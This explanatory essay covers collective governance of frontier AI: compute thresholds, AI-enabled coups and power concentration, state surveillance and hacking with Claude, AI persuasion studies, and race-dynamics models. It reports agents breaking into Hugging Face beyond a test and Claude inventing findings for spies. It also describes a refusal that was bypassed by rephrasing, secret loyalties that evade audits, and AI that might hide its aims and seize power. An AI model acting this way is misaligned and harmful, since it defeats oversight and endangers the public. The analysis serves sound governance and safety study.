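# Collective rules for powerful AI: preventing misuse by companies and governments, and sharing the gains

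## What are collective rules for powerful AI?

Collective rules for powerful AI hold many companies, many governments, or both to the same limits on how they build and use the most capable AI systems. A law that forbids every company in a country to sell its models to a secret police force is a collective rule, and so is a treaty in which states promise one another that their police will not buy them. One company's own refusal to make such sales is a company policy, which it can drop later. Supporters argue that these systems give great power to whoever controls them and that anyone who holds back alone would fall behind rivals. Opponents fear rules that slow useful work, shield the biggest firms from competition, or give too much power to their enforcers.

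Collective rules for powerful AI address the difficulty of governing a small number of very capable general-purpose systems and the few organisations able to build them. Most AI is outside their scope. An academic argued in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, that ordinary laws can govern most uses of AI most of the time, which seems right for a spam filter or a program that sorts X-rays.

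### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Examples at the end of 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which launched on 17 November according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Here, "developer" means a company or public body that trains frontier models.

Training is what makes them expensive. A model is a huge set of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights over and over until the model predicts its training text well and, in later stages, solves problem after problem correctly. Compute is the computing work that all this takes, counted in arithmetic operations. (Running a finished model takes compute too.) A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is six operations for each weight and each token, a token being a short piece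 of text:

compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, operations. A single chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,800 years. A hundred thousand such chips, working together without loss, would finish in two weeks, but someone would have to buy, house, power and cool them.

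Few organisations can build the most powerful AI models. Universities released most machine-learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant ones, according to a Stanford count cited in the *Just Security* essay. Panellists in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, repeatedly said that talent and data are concentrated in the same places as chips. Only three companies made the thirteen models that successively held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index between September 2024 and June 2026. The index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines the results of many tests into one score. OpenAI made ten of the models, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one.

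Other developers are close behind the leaders, though. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157 in July 2026, higher than any model had scored before March of that year. What rule-makers write about "the frontier" in one year will apply to more developers the next.

### How capable the models are

By late 2026, frontier models are strong at work that a computer can check and much weaker at work that requires judgment. The best score on Epoch's index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI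 Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four months on METR's original chart, or grew eightfold a year. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13%. Yet when METR had models design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's offices, and no model met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

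Observers disagree about how to read the trend. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the famous curves badly overstate what AI can do in an actual workplace, citing OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of task that its agents finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than forecast. METR, after eleven weeks at Anthropic, estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from using AI to develop AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The two claims are compatible, since Naam's concerns messy tasks and METR's concerns well-defined ones, but nobody yet knows how much of the progress on well-defined tasks carries over to messy ones.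 Measuring progress is also getting harder, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and as Lee (2026) had warned in April in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

This makes it hard to write a rule for "dangerously capable" models. One workaround is a compute threshold, which applies the rule to any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, such as 10^26 operations. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts, so the rule can apply before anyone has tested the model. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can visit, and the *Just Security* essay draws a comparison with laboratories that handle hazardous substances.

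The weakness of a compute threshold is that a model's capability can change independently of the compute used to train it. METR was confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. If better methods produce more capable models with the same 10^26 operations, a fixed threshold will gradually stop identifying the kind of models it was meant to catch. A threshold is probably best used as a simple first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely.

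### One model, good and harmful ends

Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Any paying subscriber can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse. Organisations must apply through a verification programme to use Mythos 5.2 for cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI similarly offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers. In testing, that model found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

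Firefox's engineers need a list of the browser's flaws to repair it, and an attacker would want the same list. It is hard to see how anyone could train a model to find flaws only for the engineers, because the skill is the same. That skill is already in wide use. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a spike in disclosures of software flaws after Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos. A developer can control who gets access to a model and with which safeguards, but it loses that control once it publishes the weights for anyone to download. Z.ai, a Chinese company, did this in June 2026 with GLM-5.2, which on Epoch's index outscores every model that existed before November 2025.

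The ITU's panellists treated abuse, accidents and failures of alignment (the effort to make AI do what people intend) as separate problems. Abuse, or misuse, is the deliberate use of AI to harm others or to gain power unlawfully. For example, a gang might use a model to find a way into a hospital's network, then lock the patient records and demand a ransom. In an accident, nobody intends harm, as when the hospital's own model misplaces a decimal point and recommends ten times the right dose.

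An AI can also act against its instructions. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test of a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools), the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. OpenAI has since moved more of its researchers into safety work.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ and sometimes conflict. More reliable models mean fewer wrong doses, but they are also more useful to the ransom gang. Perfect obedience would have kept the agents out of Hugging Face, but it would not protect anyone if the person giving the orders were planning a coup. Misuse by the people who own or command the models is the hardest case, because they can switch off the safeguards. At its worst, it ends in power concentration, where a few people hold power that the rest can no longer contest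 or take back.

### The parts of a rule

Five questions help in comparing rules: whom does the rule bind, what conduct does it cover, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach, and how can people change it? A duty to report serious incidents is one of the simplest rules proposed for frontier AI. Here is an invented example.

- It binds every developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A start-up that builds a travel app on somebody else's model owes nothing. If the drafters write "company" where they could have written "developer", a military laboratory that trains its own model owes nothing either.
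- Within three days of learning that one of its models has contributed to a death, a break-in or a theft of weights, the developer must tell a public office. The duty covers models in internal use as well as models on sale.
- The public office checks. It compares the reports with what it hears from hospitals, insurers and employees who come forward, because otherwise only the honest firms would ever appear in its files.
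- A developer that hides an incident pays a fine in proportion to its revenue, and after a second offence it has to admit an outside inspector.
- Each year, after a public hearing, the office may revise the threshold and the list of incidents. Only the legislature can give the office new powers.

Small differences in how a rule is drafted can determine which models it covers. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of further AI), quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the ones they sell. A reporting requirement that began on the day of release would miss these models for as long as a company used them only internally.

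The provision for change may be the most important part of a rule on AI, and it is easy to neglect. Half a century ago, David Collingridge, whose work on technology the *Just Security* essay discusses, described a dilemma. Early on, control is easy but nobody knows enough about the harms to justify it, and by the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. He advised worrying less about predicting harm and more about keeping decisions flexible or reversible. The frontier gains 14 points a year, so a threshold that takes a legislature four years to amend will be wrong for most of its life. But a rule that officials can rewrite overnight gives them a lot of power.

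### Promises, laws and agreements between states

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law requires a party to make or keep. OpenAI, for example, chooses to publish figures on how much its agents speed up research. In the same report, it argues that AI companies should be required to track and publish such figures. If a legislature adopted this proposal, OpenAI would continue doing roughly what it does now, but it would no longer be free to stop, and its rivals would have to do the same.

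METR's stay at Anthropic shows the strengths and limits of a voluntary arrangement. Anthropic opened internal data and gave METR about fifteen interviews with key staff, which METR called unprecedented access. But Anthropic kept the right to redact anything that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers that evidence had been removed but not what it was, so the public has to trust METR's judgment more than METR itself thinks ideal.

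National law binds everyone within a country's jurisdiction, whether or not they agree to it, and courts can enforce it with penalties. But it mostly stops at the border. This is one reason most governments are wary of regulating AI strictly, since the *Just Security* essay argues that they fear driving the work elsewhere. George Papandreou, a former prime minister of Greece, told the ITU's panel that governments have less power over large corporations than people suppose. A law about companies also doesn't restrain the government that passed it, unless the law also covers that government's ministries and armed forces.

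Agreements between states reach across borders, but they bind governments first, and each government then has to bind its own companies. Some aren't binding at all, such as the recommendation on the ethics of AI that UNESCO's member states unanimously adopted in November 2021. The bodies that negotiate these agreements also give private companies little role, which is odd for a technology that private companies mostly build. Voluntary promises, national laws and international agreements can be combined. For example, a reporting duty could start as a promise among a few firms, become law in one country, and later require several countries to share incident reports with each other.

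### Why the gains belong to the same question

People who bear the risks of a technology will ask what they get from it. A country with no frontier AI developer has no say in whether a model is built, but a ransom gang can still use that model to attack its hospitals. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told the ITU's panel that unchecked risk-taking by a few elites could endanger communities worldwide, including those in the Global South. Other panellists worried that the benefits would go to people already in power while the wider public bore the risks. Workers in rich countries who expect to lose their jobs to AI make the same complaint.

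Fairness is one reason to take the complaint seriously. Another is that rules need people to accept them, and offering a share of the gains is one of the few ways to persuade a reluctant state to join. The International Atomic Energy Agency rests on such a bargain, in which states get wide access to the peaceful uses of nuclear technology in exchange for promising not to build weapons with it. A 2021 proposal for an AI agency on the same model, by the same writer as the *Just Security* essay, acknowledges that the comparison is limited. Nuclear work needs particular materials, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and difficult to hide. Neither is likely to be true of AI used as a weapon. The nuclear agency's founders also negotiated while people still felt the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

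Benefit sharing is the usual name for arrangements that give people or countries without frontier developers part of the gains from AI. The ITU's panellists suggested international computing facilities, joint research centres and registries of open-source models. The kind of benefit a country receives affects safety as well as fairness. Unlike a share of the revenue or cheap medical advice from a model that runs elsewhere, a copy of the model's weights gives whoever holds it a new means of attack, because they can remove the safeguards.

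## How could companies and governments misuse powerful AI?

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. A president who wants to arrest his opponents needs clerks to draw up the lists, police officers to make the arrests and soldiers who will stand aside, and any of them can stall, refuse or tell a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this check, because machines could do the work of these people and would follow orders that people might refuse.

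The need for other people's cooperation is a strong check on power. Armies in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, since soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their comrades to be loyal too. Large undertakings outside the army also need many people who think the work is at least acceptable. Running Amazon alone takes 1.5 million people, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A ruler with an AI workforce wouldn't have to convince anyone. Strikes would be less effective if machines could do the strikers' jobs, and once the ruler was secure, he could replace even the allies who had helped him.

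All this assumes AI that outdoes the best human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots as capable as soldiers. The authors say that the AI of April 2025 was far from this. Some of today's models beat experts at persuasion, but none has all these abilities. If such AI arrives, the authors think three things would make it easier to seize power: AI that is openly loyal to a leader, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and powerful AI that only a few people can use.

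### AI that is openly loyal to a leader

A company head can get an obedient AI workforce through ordinary management decisions. Suppose a company trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some of the engineers want it to have ethical limits as well, but managers overrule them because the limits would slow the work down. As the AI takes over more jobs, fewer people remain who could object to an order or report it. The company head can then give instructions that human engineers would have balked at, such as tampering with the next model. He may not clearly break the law until he uses what the AI workforce has built against the government.

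A head of state is better placed to seize power, since he often already commands the armed forces. In Forethought's scenario, tension with a rival power is rising and the army buys robots to replace soldiers. The president argues, plausibly, that as commander-in-chief he must be able to direct them. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the president, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The president then orders the robots to surround the parliament, and they obey, though human soldiers might have refused.

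A president could also use the civil service to expand his power more slowly. Governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers. With cheap AI officials, a president could have every tax return from the opposition's donors scrutinized while his own donors' returns go unchecked. He could also staff the electoral commission with AI systems that put his directives first. Political scientists call it backsliding when a leader works within the system to remove the limits on his power. Many of the steps are legal or nearly so.

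Leaders have legitimate authority, so simply forbidding AI systems to be loyal to them would not work. An army whose robots ignored the commander-in-chief would also be dangerous, and it isn't obvious what a robot should do when a court and a president disagree about what is legal.

### AI that is secretly loyal

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI system, to serve one person or group. The system does its normal work until it gets a chance to help that person or group.

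Forethought considers company heads the most likely to try this. A company head could have his AI workforce build the loyalty into the company's next model without involving any human engineers. That model would help develop its successors and pass the loyalty on to them, and the army would eventually buy military systems derived from those successors. The army would test the systems, but if the company were far ahead of everyone else, outside testers might not have AI good enough to find the hidden loyalty. If it went undetected, the company head would only have to give the order for the systems to act.

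A head of state would first need control over an AI developer, since he doesn't train models himself. He could get it by merging the country's AI companies into a national project and putting a loyal official in charge. He could justify the merger by saying that terrorists or rival states might otherwise steal the companies' models. The project would then supply its models to ministries, courts and the parliament, presented as neutral assistants. In a constitutional crisis, the models would all give advice that favoured him.

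In 2025, Forethought judged that it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built small models with a narrow secret loyalty and found that black-box tests seldom detected it.

### Strong AI that only a few people can use

Access to the strongest AI could narrow in two ways. Fewer developers may be able to afford to train it as costs rise, and each developer may let fewer of its employees use its best model. In 2025, many employees of AI companies could use versions of new models with few safeguards, and the public got restricted versions some months later. Forethought expects companies to tighten employee access as models become more dangerous, but thinks a chief executive could insist on an exemption.

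In the company version of the story, a firm automates its own research before anyone else and pulls ahead. It automates office work and then physical work, earns enormous sums, and builds factories and general-purpose robots, all of which is legal. When the government moves to break up the monopoly, the chief executive orders the factories to make armed drones. Until now, governments could notice and shut down a private army because it took years to build and many people to staff, but this one would need very little time and almost no people.

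In the scenario where a head of state seizes power, a new agency takes over frontier AI development in the name of national security, and he reserves its best systems for himself. His party uses them to plan its campaigns and wins huge majorities, and he has opponents watched and prosecuted wherever the law gives him a pretext. Then he stages a cyberattack on the country's own infrastructure, blames a foreign power and claims emergency powers. By the time he dissolves the legislature, nobody can stop him.

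The early steps in both stories are easy to believe because they are legal and people have ordinary motives for taking them. The later steps require a lead in AI so large that nobody else's AI can recognize the plan or defend against it.

### When a seizure of power becomes extreme power concentration

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, set three conditions for such concentration. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor or group must use it to severely disempower a majority of the world's people, and the disempowerment must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. By "power" they mean the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. A coup in one country, however terrible, would not necessarily qualify, because it might not last or affect people elsewhere.

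An invented scenario from 80,000 Hours meets the definition. In it, a company called Apex automates AI research in 2029. The American government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a council of officials and executives, and Apex supplies the council's computer systems and AI advisers. By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other economies have stagnated, and news, advice and official briefings all pass through systems that quietly favour the executives. The executives owe their power to AI, and few people have a real say in important decisions. The scenario also meets the third part of the definition, because people can't organise against influence they can't see, though a leak might expose it.

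Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a new surveillance platform, built for Mali's state intelligence service, that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. AI helped the service acquire power, which it may use to disempower a great many Malians. But the case doesn't meet the definition, because Malians are a small part of the world's population and nothing suggests that the arrangement is irreversible. The service's employees can still defect, and the government it serves can fall.

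The third part of the definition matters most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that concentration alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Stead and Hobbs suggest some possible reasons. People whose work nobody needs can't bargain by withholding it. A dictator's death has often ended his policies, but an AI that runs his government could continue them indefinitely.

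### Surveillance

Most known misuse is less dramatic. Between January and July 2026, Anthropic found and banned accounts used for surveillance by people with links to the governments of Mali, China, Iran and other countries.

In Mali, a single consultant used Claude in place of an engineering staff to build a platform that collects call records, text messages and voice traffic from all three national mobile operators and can produce a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but he had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part that writes the dossiers. Anthropic closed his account, but this didn't stop the platform, which runs on other models on local machines.

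A Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious groups has gone from many teams of analysts to one office, where an AI assistant produces thousands of investigations a month. In another Chinese case, Anthropic's Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user asked again in a different way and got a document naming ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning. Anthropic admits its safeguards did not work in every case.

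Jacob Klein, who runs threat intelligence at Anthropic, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than changing whom governments target. Even if the targets stay the same, this is a concern, because the cost of wages has helped limit surveillance, and an analyst who no longer has a job can't refuse an order or leak a file. In these offices, AI has already begun to replace people who might have said no, which is the first step in Forethought's argument.

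This problem extends beyond dictatorships and frontier models. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems across different kinds of regime and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as pooled data and gaps in oversight, don't depend on regime type or advanced AI. Stead and Hobbs call the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic a "warning shot". None of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models, so a rule that covered only the most capable models would have missed them.

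### State hacking

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed an espionage operation, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

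The division of labour was new. The human operators picked the targets and told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms testing defences. Claude then did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, from looking for weaknesses to sorting the stolen data. The operators stepped in at a few points to approve the next stage. In one example, one to four hours of work by Claude required two to ten minutes of a person's time.

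Only Anthropic has the full records, and because it sells AI to defenders, it has some interest in telling a dramatic story. But its account isn't flattering, since it reports that the cover story worked for a while and that Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. Claude claimed to have passwords that didn't work and secrets that turned out to be public, so the operators had to check everything.

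By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that the same way of working had spread to criminals and lone hackers. It also described a group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, using methods consistent with Russian state espionage. When security software detected the group's malware, the group's AI agents rewrote the code until it went undetected.

### Political persuasion

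In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI can out-argue skilled people. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people from an online panel took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that discussed a non-political topic. After the conversation, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, they rated the position again.

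The human debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win £1,000. The table shows the average shift in opinion compared with the control chats, and how much further AI moved people.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
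| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The coaching didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier work that fits these results, in which filling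 a message with facts mattered more than tailoring it to the person, though studies disagree about the effect of tailoring.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control chats, AI increased donations by 21.3 pence on average, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked the same people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, and neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were paid to sit through a long chat with a stranger, which few voters would do for free. So the study gives little reason to think one conversation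 could swing an election. A government or company that talks to the same people every week might do better, but nobody has tested that yet.

Some governments are already trying to misuse AI. Anthropic traced one operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates, who used Claude alongside about 300 fake social media accounts and had it ghost-write testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. The company couldn't confirm that anyone delivered the testimony.

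### A company's private use of its best models

Developers use their models internally for months before releasing them, and they never release some models. This is not wrong in itself, and holding back a dangerous model may be the responsible choice. It becomes misuse if a company uses the model against others, for example to break into a competitor's network.

Subtler uses are harder to classify as misuse. A company could design a separate lobbying campaign for each member of a legislature, or train its AI assistant, which millions of people consult, to give advice that favours the company. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if both sides in an election could buy the same persuasive AI, its maker would still decide which positions it would argue for.

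There is little public evidence of deliberate misuse of this kind, but it's hard to know whether that means it is rare. The surveillance and hacking cases were discovered because a company was monitoring its customers. When the company itself is the user, outsiders mostly have to rely on employees to report misuse.

### Objections

So far, investigators have seen states use AI in place of analysts, programmers and hackers, and researchers have measured how well it persuades people. Nobody has seen a robot army obey a president over the law, a secretly loyal AI at work in a government, or a developer so far ahead that the rest of its country couldn't resist it. The case for these later steps rests on argument, and most of the objections concern them. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) describes research on people who use AI to seek power as largely theoretical.

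One objection is that coups need physical force, which software alone can't supply. Forethought replies that a few battalions have been enough in the past, when they could keep other forces from intervening, and that a leader who dismantles democracy from within may need even less. The first point is weaker than it looks, because those battalions could win when other soldiers decided to stay out of the fight, and soldiers might decide differently if the force in the capital were machines controlled by one man. Someone would also have to deploy those machines first. The second point is more convincing, since a leader who works within the system doesn't need to defeat an army.

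Another objection is that rivals would respond. Forethought agrees that if many people had equally strong AI, they could keep one another in check. Moonshot and others currently seem close behind the leading AI companies, and a lead of a few months wouldn't let the head of a company overpower a country. That lead could matter more if AI dramatically sped up AI research, because the leader might then make years' worth of progress in those months. Competition among companies also does less to restrain a president who can give orders to all of them. 80,000 Hours adds that most powerful people would be worse off if someone else seized power, so they have good reason to resist, provided they can tell what is happening.

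Today's AI systems are also unreliable, which protects against coups much better than against spying. Claude's invented passwords were only a nuisance to the spies, who could move on to the next target. Police who use AI to pick out dissidents can tolerate mistakes too, since the harm falls on the people they wrongly question. Coup plotters have less room for error, because a failed coup usually ends in prison or worse. How long AI will stay unreliable is uncertain, and it may never become as capable as Forethought's argument requires.

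Models don't reliably refuse to help, either. Martorell and colleagues sent 24 models requests for help in taking power from someone else, and on average the models refused 23.6% of them. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society. Many of the requests were fairly innocent, set in workplaces or in fiction, and none specified an unlawful method, so a perfect model wouldn't refuse them all. But a developer can train a version that refuses almost nothing, so refusals are a poor defence against the developer's own leaders.

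A would-be dictator might also hesitate if he suspected that the AI would turn on him, but an AI that was good at hiding its aims would give him no reason to suspect it. Forethought says the coup might then succeed for a time, until the AI systems seized power themselves.

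## Why not leave restraint to each company and each state?

A company or state can hold back on its own. A developer can stop training a model that worries it, or spend another month checking it for hidden loyalties. A government can forbid its own agencies to use a tool they want. But caution takes time and money, and a rival that skips it may get ahead. Companies and states therefore face a collective action problem. Each does better by hurrying, so they all hurry, even though all would be better off if everyone held back.

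Whether AI developers are in that position depends on how much they gain by hurrying. Two small games with invented numbers show the exact conditions.

### When hurrying always pays

Developers A and B are each about to train a new model. Each can hurry or be careful, which means testing the model thoroughly and guarding it well. Neither knows what the other will choose. The numbers measure how good each outcome is for a developer, counting money, influence and safety together.

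| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A hurries | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets 3 points by being careful and 4 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by hurrying. A gains one point by hurrying either way, so it doesn't need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both hurry and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't help, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own.

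A penalty can help. Suppose a regulator fines a hurried developer an amount F and catches it with probability p. Hurrying then costs p × F on average, so it is worth 4 − pF against a careful rival and 1 − pF against a hurried one. Care is the better choice in both cases once

p × F > 1

A regulator that detects one case in four needs a penalty above 4, which is more than a developer can gain from the best outcome in the table. If it detects one case in twenty, the penalty has to exceed 20. A company can't pay more than it owns, so beyond some point only better detection, not a bigger fine, can increase deterrence. Both developers have reason to welcome the fine, provided the regulator doesn't punish careful firms by mistake, because each ends up with 3 instead of 1 and never has to pay it.

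Real developers face this choice repeatedly, which gives them another way to sustain restraint. Each could be careful as long as the other is, and hurry forever after a breach. Cheating would then bring 4 once and 1 in every later round, while restraint would bring 3 every round. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice even without a regulator if a developer values each round more than a third as much as the one before. But each developer must be able to see whether the other hurried, and must expect later rounds. The threat of losing future gains won't deter a developer who thinks the next model will settle the race for good.

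### When care depends on trust

If the 4 is changed to a 2, a developer that hurries while its rival is careful still wins the race, but the prize is smaller, perhaps because a hurried model is likely to do damage that also hurts its maker. A now does better by being careful if B is careful (3 against 2), but still does better by hurrying if B hurries (1 against 0). The same is true for B, so each developer does best by doing what the other does.

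A's choice therefore depends on q, the probability that B is careful. Being careful is worth 3q to A on average, and hurrying is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Being careful is at least as good as hurrying when 3q ≥ 1 + q, or when q is at least one half. With the same preferences, a developer will be careful if it puts the chance of a careful rival at 60% and will hurry if it puts that chance at 40%.

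Here developers need reassurance more than punishment. Outside evaluators who can confirm that a rival is running its tests may be enough, or a credible joint announcement may be. A weak penalty is also more effective than it would be in the dilemma. An expected fine of half a point lowers the level of trust A needs, from one half to one quarter.

The more developers there are, the harder it is for each to trust that all the others will be careful. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful, and one hurried rival is enough to make the developer's own caution pointless. The chance that all four are careful is 0.8^4, or about 41%, so the developer hurries too.

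Nobody knows which of the two games AI developers are playing, and they may not all be playing the same one. An executive who thinks a hurried model would be harmless to its maker sees the payoff from rushing as the 4 in the table, while one who fears a disaster sees it as the 2. Reassurance works only in the trust game, but detection and penalties work in both. That favours rules with penalties, though they cost more and give an enforcer more power.

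States can play either game too. A government can fine the companies on its territory, but no one can fine a large state, so restraint between states has to rest mostly on trust or on what each state expects from the next round.

### A race among many teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 1.5 that takes every precaution scores 0.5, so it loses to a less capable team with capability 1.0 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.8. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with safety 0.2 leaves the world with an 80% chance of disaster.

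A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth its safety level s times e. Against this, the cut makes disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Gain and loss balance at

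s = μ / (e × n)

with s held at 1 if the formula gives more. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A larger μ means more safety, because a team gains little by skimping when capability decides the race.

What the teams know matters as well. For e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas for the three cases the authors study give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know about capability | Two teams | Five teams |
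|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowing how capable each team is makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak will cut its safety to stay in it. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety can be no higher than its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity, a leader 0.3 ahead of the runner-up keeps its safety at 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

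Both patterns have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1% for five. When enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

The model assumes one race with one finish and a disaster equally bad for everyone, and it leaves out customers, courts and regulators. Its percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, but the direction of its results is more useful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, yet Forethought's coup scenarios also begin with mergers and long leads. If one careful developer were far ahead of the rest, haste would be less of a danger, but everyone would be more exposed to misuse by whoever ran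 that developer.

The result on information also conflicts with calls for openness. OpenAI says it will publish its progress on "perplexity", its closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). In the race model, such figures could frighten a leading developer into cutting corners. In the trust game, developers need to know how careful their rivals are instead. Rule-makers can't completely separate information about care from information about capability, because a limit that starts at a certain capability requires someone to measure it. Outsiders already rank the leading models in public, so one more published number probably does little extra harm.

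### The second half of 2026

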